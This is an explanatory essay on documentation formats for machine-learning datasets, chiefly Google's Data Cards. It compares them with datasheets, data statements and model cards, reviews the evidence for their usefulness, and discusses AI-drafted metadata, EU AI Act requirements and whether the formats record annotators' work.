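A datasheet would spread this information over several sections. Under composition, the creators would describe the label and give the number of people in each category. Under collection, they would explain whether the people in the photographs had reported their gender or somebody had inferred it, and whether anyone had checked the answers. They would describe the labelling work and unsuitable uses in two other sections. No question is specifically about why they decided to label gender, although they could explain this when describing the dataset's purpose.

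A data statement applies only to datasets that contain language, such as the Wikipedia biographies. Its writers would describe the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, first languages and training, and link to the annotation instructions. Under the guide, writers should also say whether information about language users' gender is self-reported or estimated, and should not use software that guesses gender from names. In the biographies, the language users are the Wikipedia editors who wrote the text. The statement has no demographic element for the people the biographies are about, so information about their gender would have to go elsewhere in it.

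A model's developers would use the gender label to compare error rates in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that come from the people themselves or that are clearly marked as perceived. If neither is possible, they suggest using public figures whose identities are known. They also say it is not always clear whether a dataset should have gender labels. A reader of the card would learn whether the model works less well for one group, but would probably need the dataset's documentation to learn how annotators assigned people to that group.

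A Data Card puts most of this in one section on human attributes, which covers the label's source, its distribution and the producers' reasons for including it. The MIAP card lists the percentages, the reasons for keeping the labels and the risks of using them on one page.

That card describes the annotators as paid workers based in India, but does not give their number, ages or genders. This matters because the labels record how these workers perceived the people in the photographs, and the producers say that norms of gender expression vary between cultures. Google's full template has fields for annotators' languages, locations and genders. The data statements guide also suggests reporting their age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status.

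## Is there evidence that Data Cards work, or work better?

There is little direct evidence that Data Cards work, and apparently none that they work better than datasheets. Most of the evidence comes from the people who designed the format, at the company where they designed it. Outside researchers have studied datasheets, model cards and Hugging Face dataset cards, but their findings apply to Data Cards only by analogy.

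### Evidence from Google

Pushkarna and colleagues report some encouraging signs. After the MIAP dataset was released, some readers said its card was useful and looked for templates to write their own. Google employees who came across finished cards began writing them without being told to. Teams that wrote several cards also became more precise about what they did not know.

Some people liked the format, but nobody compared readers who had a Data Card with readers who had a datasheet or an ordinary description. It is therefore unknown whether the card helped anyone choose a better dataset or spot more problems. The producers of the MIAP dataset had no contact with the people using their data and could not watch them read the card. The paper gives no figures for the growth in voluntary cards. That growth may be due as much to enthusiastic colleagues as to the format.

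The Data Cards paper examines how more than 18 producers made and maintained cards, and it reports several problems. Producers copied errors from old cards, deleted questions that later teams needed, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. Using "N/A" this way undermines the aim of explaining what is uncertain. For example, a reader who sees "N/A" beside a question about children's data may conclude that the dataset contains none, when nobody checked.

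The Data Cards paper's remedies for errors and "N/A" answers include having reviewers rate cards, starting cards earlier, and linking cards to the systems that process the data so that figures stay current. The paper does not report whether any of these measures reduced either problem.

Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack quantitative measures of the cards' value, and say that defining such measures will require broad and deep adoption across the industry. Measuring long-term effects may require that, but a basic test of whether a document helps its readers can be done on a much smaller scale.

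### Do readers notice more?

The nearest thing to such a test concerns datasheets. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, a dissertation, Boyd (2020) set out to learn whether measures like these help engineers find and address ethical concerns. The following year, Boyd published an experiment on datasheets with 23 machine-learning engineers, which Mishra summarises in slides for a university course. Engineers who received a datasheet were more likely than the others to mention possible ethical problems while they worked. All but one of them opened and referred to the datasheet, and they relied on it heavily when working out the details of a problem.

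The experiment divided only 23 people between conditions, so one or two unusual participants could change the result noticeably. Engineers who mention a problem also may not go on to fix it. Still, the experiment observed engineers at work instead of asking them whether they liked a template, which makes it better evidence than anything available for Data Cards.

Data Cards probably share some of this benefit, since they can contain the same warnings as datasheets. Boyd's experiment cannot show whether arranging the warnings in rows, from overview to detail, makes them easier to find. Recent preprints on dataset documentation appear to include no comparable experiment on Data Cards and no larger repeat of Boyd's.

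Interviews suggest that practitioners want better documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, who considered documentation one of the biggest challenges in building machine-learning systems. The study concluded that public datasets' documentation was "never sufficient" for teams building models to understand the data. Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners about what they need from dataset documentation, and *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as a reason to fit documentation into the tools and routines people already have.

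Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, about their own templates for complying with the European Union's AI Act. Five found these easier to follow than templates such as datasheets, which they considered abstract and harder to fill in. But seven worried that the new templates were so comprehensive that they would overwhelm somebody responsible for a single task. As in the Google studies, the evidence consists of opinions people gave to the format's designers. The interviews did not compare the templates with Data Cards.

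Documentation may also be useful to software engineers who build a model or dataset into a larger system. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, analysed more than 1,200 sentences from ten model cards and ten datasheets, but no Data Cards. They found a significant amount of information that engineers could turn into requirements, along with repetition and uneven detail. They looked for high-quality examples, so ordinary documents may be less useful.

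### What do people leave blank?

A template can help readers only if dataset creators use it. Hugging Face offers an official template for dataset cards, and Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined what creators did with it. Of the 24,065 datasets on the platform on 16 March 2023, only 7,433 (30.9 percent) had a card with any content, although these datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads.

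Yang and colleagues found that 86 percent of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards had some content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but well-resourced teams may also produce both better datasets and fuller cards, and creators may improve a card once a dataset becomes popular. The researchers identified sections by their headings and checked whether each had content, so a card they counted as complete could still be wrong.

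In the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70 percent of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1 percent. When writers included that section, it averaged about 98 words. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) similarly found that ethical considerations received the least attention in 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards on the same platform.

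This fits the experience at Google, where producers found questions about human decisions and reasons the hardest to answer. Hugging Face's template has headings for biases and limitations, but these were evidently not enough. The Data Cards method might do better, because it requires a question about reasons for every new topic. Researchers could check this by measuring a set of Data Cards in the same way, but nobody seems to have.

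Completeness is a rough proxy for usefulness. When Yang and colleagues asked people to rate dataset cards, comprehensive content strongly influenced their ratings of overall quality, but those ratings don't measure whether a card leads to better decisions. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) leaves testing with target users to future work.

### How do reviews of documentation formats treat Data Cards?

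Several recent papers compare many documentation formats at once. They mention Data Cards more often than they assess them.

The broadest comparison is a 2023 European review by Micheli and colleagues of 36 ways of documenting datasets, models and AI systems. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) summarises the review as finding that the 36 practices broadly matched the transparency requirements in the AI Act and other European initiatives, but fell short in describing whole AI systems and the settings in which people use them. The summary does not single out Data Cards, so it does not show how they rank against other formats.

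In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) listed 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines, documentation formats and real model cards. They deliberately left dataset formats out of the analysis. In a brief survey of related work, they say that some dataset formats ask more explicit ethical questions than model cards do. They count Data Cards as a dataset format, but do not say which formats ask the more explicit questions.

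*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for reporting how well AI models perform on tests. In its table, every column is blank for Data Cards, which means "out of scope" rather than a poor result. Data Cards describe datasets, so they have no log of a model's test runs.

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) are partly wrong when they write in *Eval Factsheets* that Pushkarna and colleagues created Data Cards "for TensorFlow datasets with interactive visualization". The Data Cards paper does not tie the format to TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning. The part about visualisation is more accurate, because the design allows interactive elements, but both case studies produced static PDFs. A team that relied on this description might rule out Data Cards for no good reason.

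### Can software read them, or write them?

Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) say in *CroissantMiner* that Data Cards, datasheets, data statements and model cards all largely produce text that takes a lot of work to create and is difficult to standardise and hard to reuse at scale. To give a sense of that scale, Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets. *Symphony* (2022), a paper on interactive tools for machine learning, adds that documents like datasheets are separate from the data, so somebody has to update them by hand. The same is true of the PDFs in the Data Cards case studies.

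One response is Croissant, a metadata format that stores facts about a dataset in fixed fields that software can search and check. The version used in CroissantMiner has 10 fields for basics such as the licence and language, and 20 for responsible AI, including how people collected and labelled the data. The large platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support Croissant. In 2026 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required the responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submission. No comparable requirement seems to exist for Data Cards.

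Croissant also takes work. After the 2025 conference, 16 percent of authors in its datasets track reported trouble submitting, mainly because of rules on hosting data and the need to generate Croissant metadata. Fixed fields also do not guarantee comparable answers, because many of the responsible-AI fields contain free text.

Arda and colleagues had 22 people judge whether entries drafted by an AI model were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.96 for whether a dataset is updated live but only 0.46 for how its makers preprocessed the data. For the dataset's publisher, agreement was slightly worse than chance. Some people took the publisher to be the platform hosting the data, and others the venue where the paper appeared or the authors' employer.

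AI could take over some of the writing. Arda and colleagues gave 24 systems the text of 88 papers about datasets and scored the Croissant entries the systems wrote, giving partial credit for some answers. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper in a single pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. It may have had a small advantage, because a related Claude model drafted the reference answers before people corrected them. Newer models may well do better.

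However, a better model cannot extract what a paper leaves out. In the human-checked collection, the answer was missing from the paper for 35.6 percent of the responsible-AI entries, compared with 11.9 percent of the basic ones. Somebody still has to ask the people who made the dataset for those missing answers.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the contents of a Data Card. The researchers adapted their dataset fields from the Data Cards paper, added some for generative AI, and asked ten models to write cards from research papers alone. The table gives the results for the best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

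| | Cards for datasets | Cards for models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, as rated by AI judges (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.55 |
| Share of the reference card's completed fields that the model also completed | 70.2% | 78.6% |

All ten systems received lower quality ratings for datasets than for models. Zhang and colleagues say this is because research papers often treat datasets as a side matter and describe them briefly. On average, the systems completed more than 70 percent of the expected fields on explicit subjects such as performance metrics, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance.

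These scores warrant some caution because AI systems also wrote the reference cards, and people rated the quality of only 100 of them. The winning model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage in reproducing them.

Both projects treat automatic output as a draft for people to check. This fits the Data Cards paper's position that software should supply statistics and people should explain their reasons, but it leaves the most laborious part of the work undone. Neither project tested whether people make better decisions after reading a machine-written card.

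### Do they meet legal requirements?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation in advance and keep it up to date. Lucaj and colleagues consider Data Cards, datasheets and model cards a useful starting point, but say existing practices lack the detail the law requires about software versions, deployment, human oversight and how systems interact.

This is only partly fair as a criticism of Data Cards, because most of the missing items describe a complete AI system, and a Data Card describes one dataset that might be used in many systems. It would be more useful to know whether a Data Card covers what the Act requires about data. Golpayegani and colleagues cite an earlier review of six widely used formats, which found that most of them, especially datasheets, covered this information well. They do not report a result for Data Cards.

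Golpayegani and colleagues point out that a provider must document components made by others, including how the makers labelled their training data. A provider who buys or downloads a dataset may be unable to reconstruct this information, so a Data Card written by the original team would be valuable. The Data Card template has fields for labelling and regulatory compliance, although filling them in does not make a system compliant.

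Lucaj and colleagues want each version of a document to stay fixed, so that people can later see what it contained when the provider made a decision. But Pushkarna and her coauthors want a Data Card to grow as people use the dataset and report problems. A provider could do both by saving every old version, but it would have to plan for this from the start.

A suitable template may also be of little use to people who do not know what the law requires. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, and the 13 without a legal background were generally unaware of the Act's documentation requirements.

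### Whose work do they leave out?

In a 2021 paper on computer vision datasets, Miceli and colleagues raise a different objection, that documenting the finished dataset can hide the labour and power relations behind it. Suppose a client gives an annotation company a list of categories, and the workers think some of the categories make no sense but have no way to object. The client might later write a document that reproduces the instructions accurately but leaves out the disagreement. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) also notes that people mostly document data that already exists.

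The Data Cards method partly addresses this. Pushkarna and colleagues count annotators among a dataset's producers, and a team could use the "who" column of the OFTEn grid to ask who chose the categories and who could change them.

However, the paper does not mention any annotators working on the cards in its two case studies. None of the template's 31 themes is specifically about annotators' pay, which a datasheet asks about. A question about pay would be easy to add, but the team that commissioned the work decides whether to add it, and may prefer not to publish the answer.
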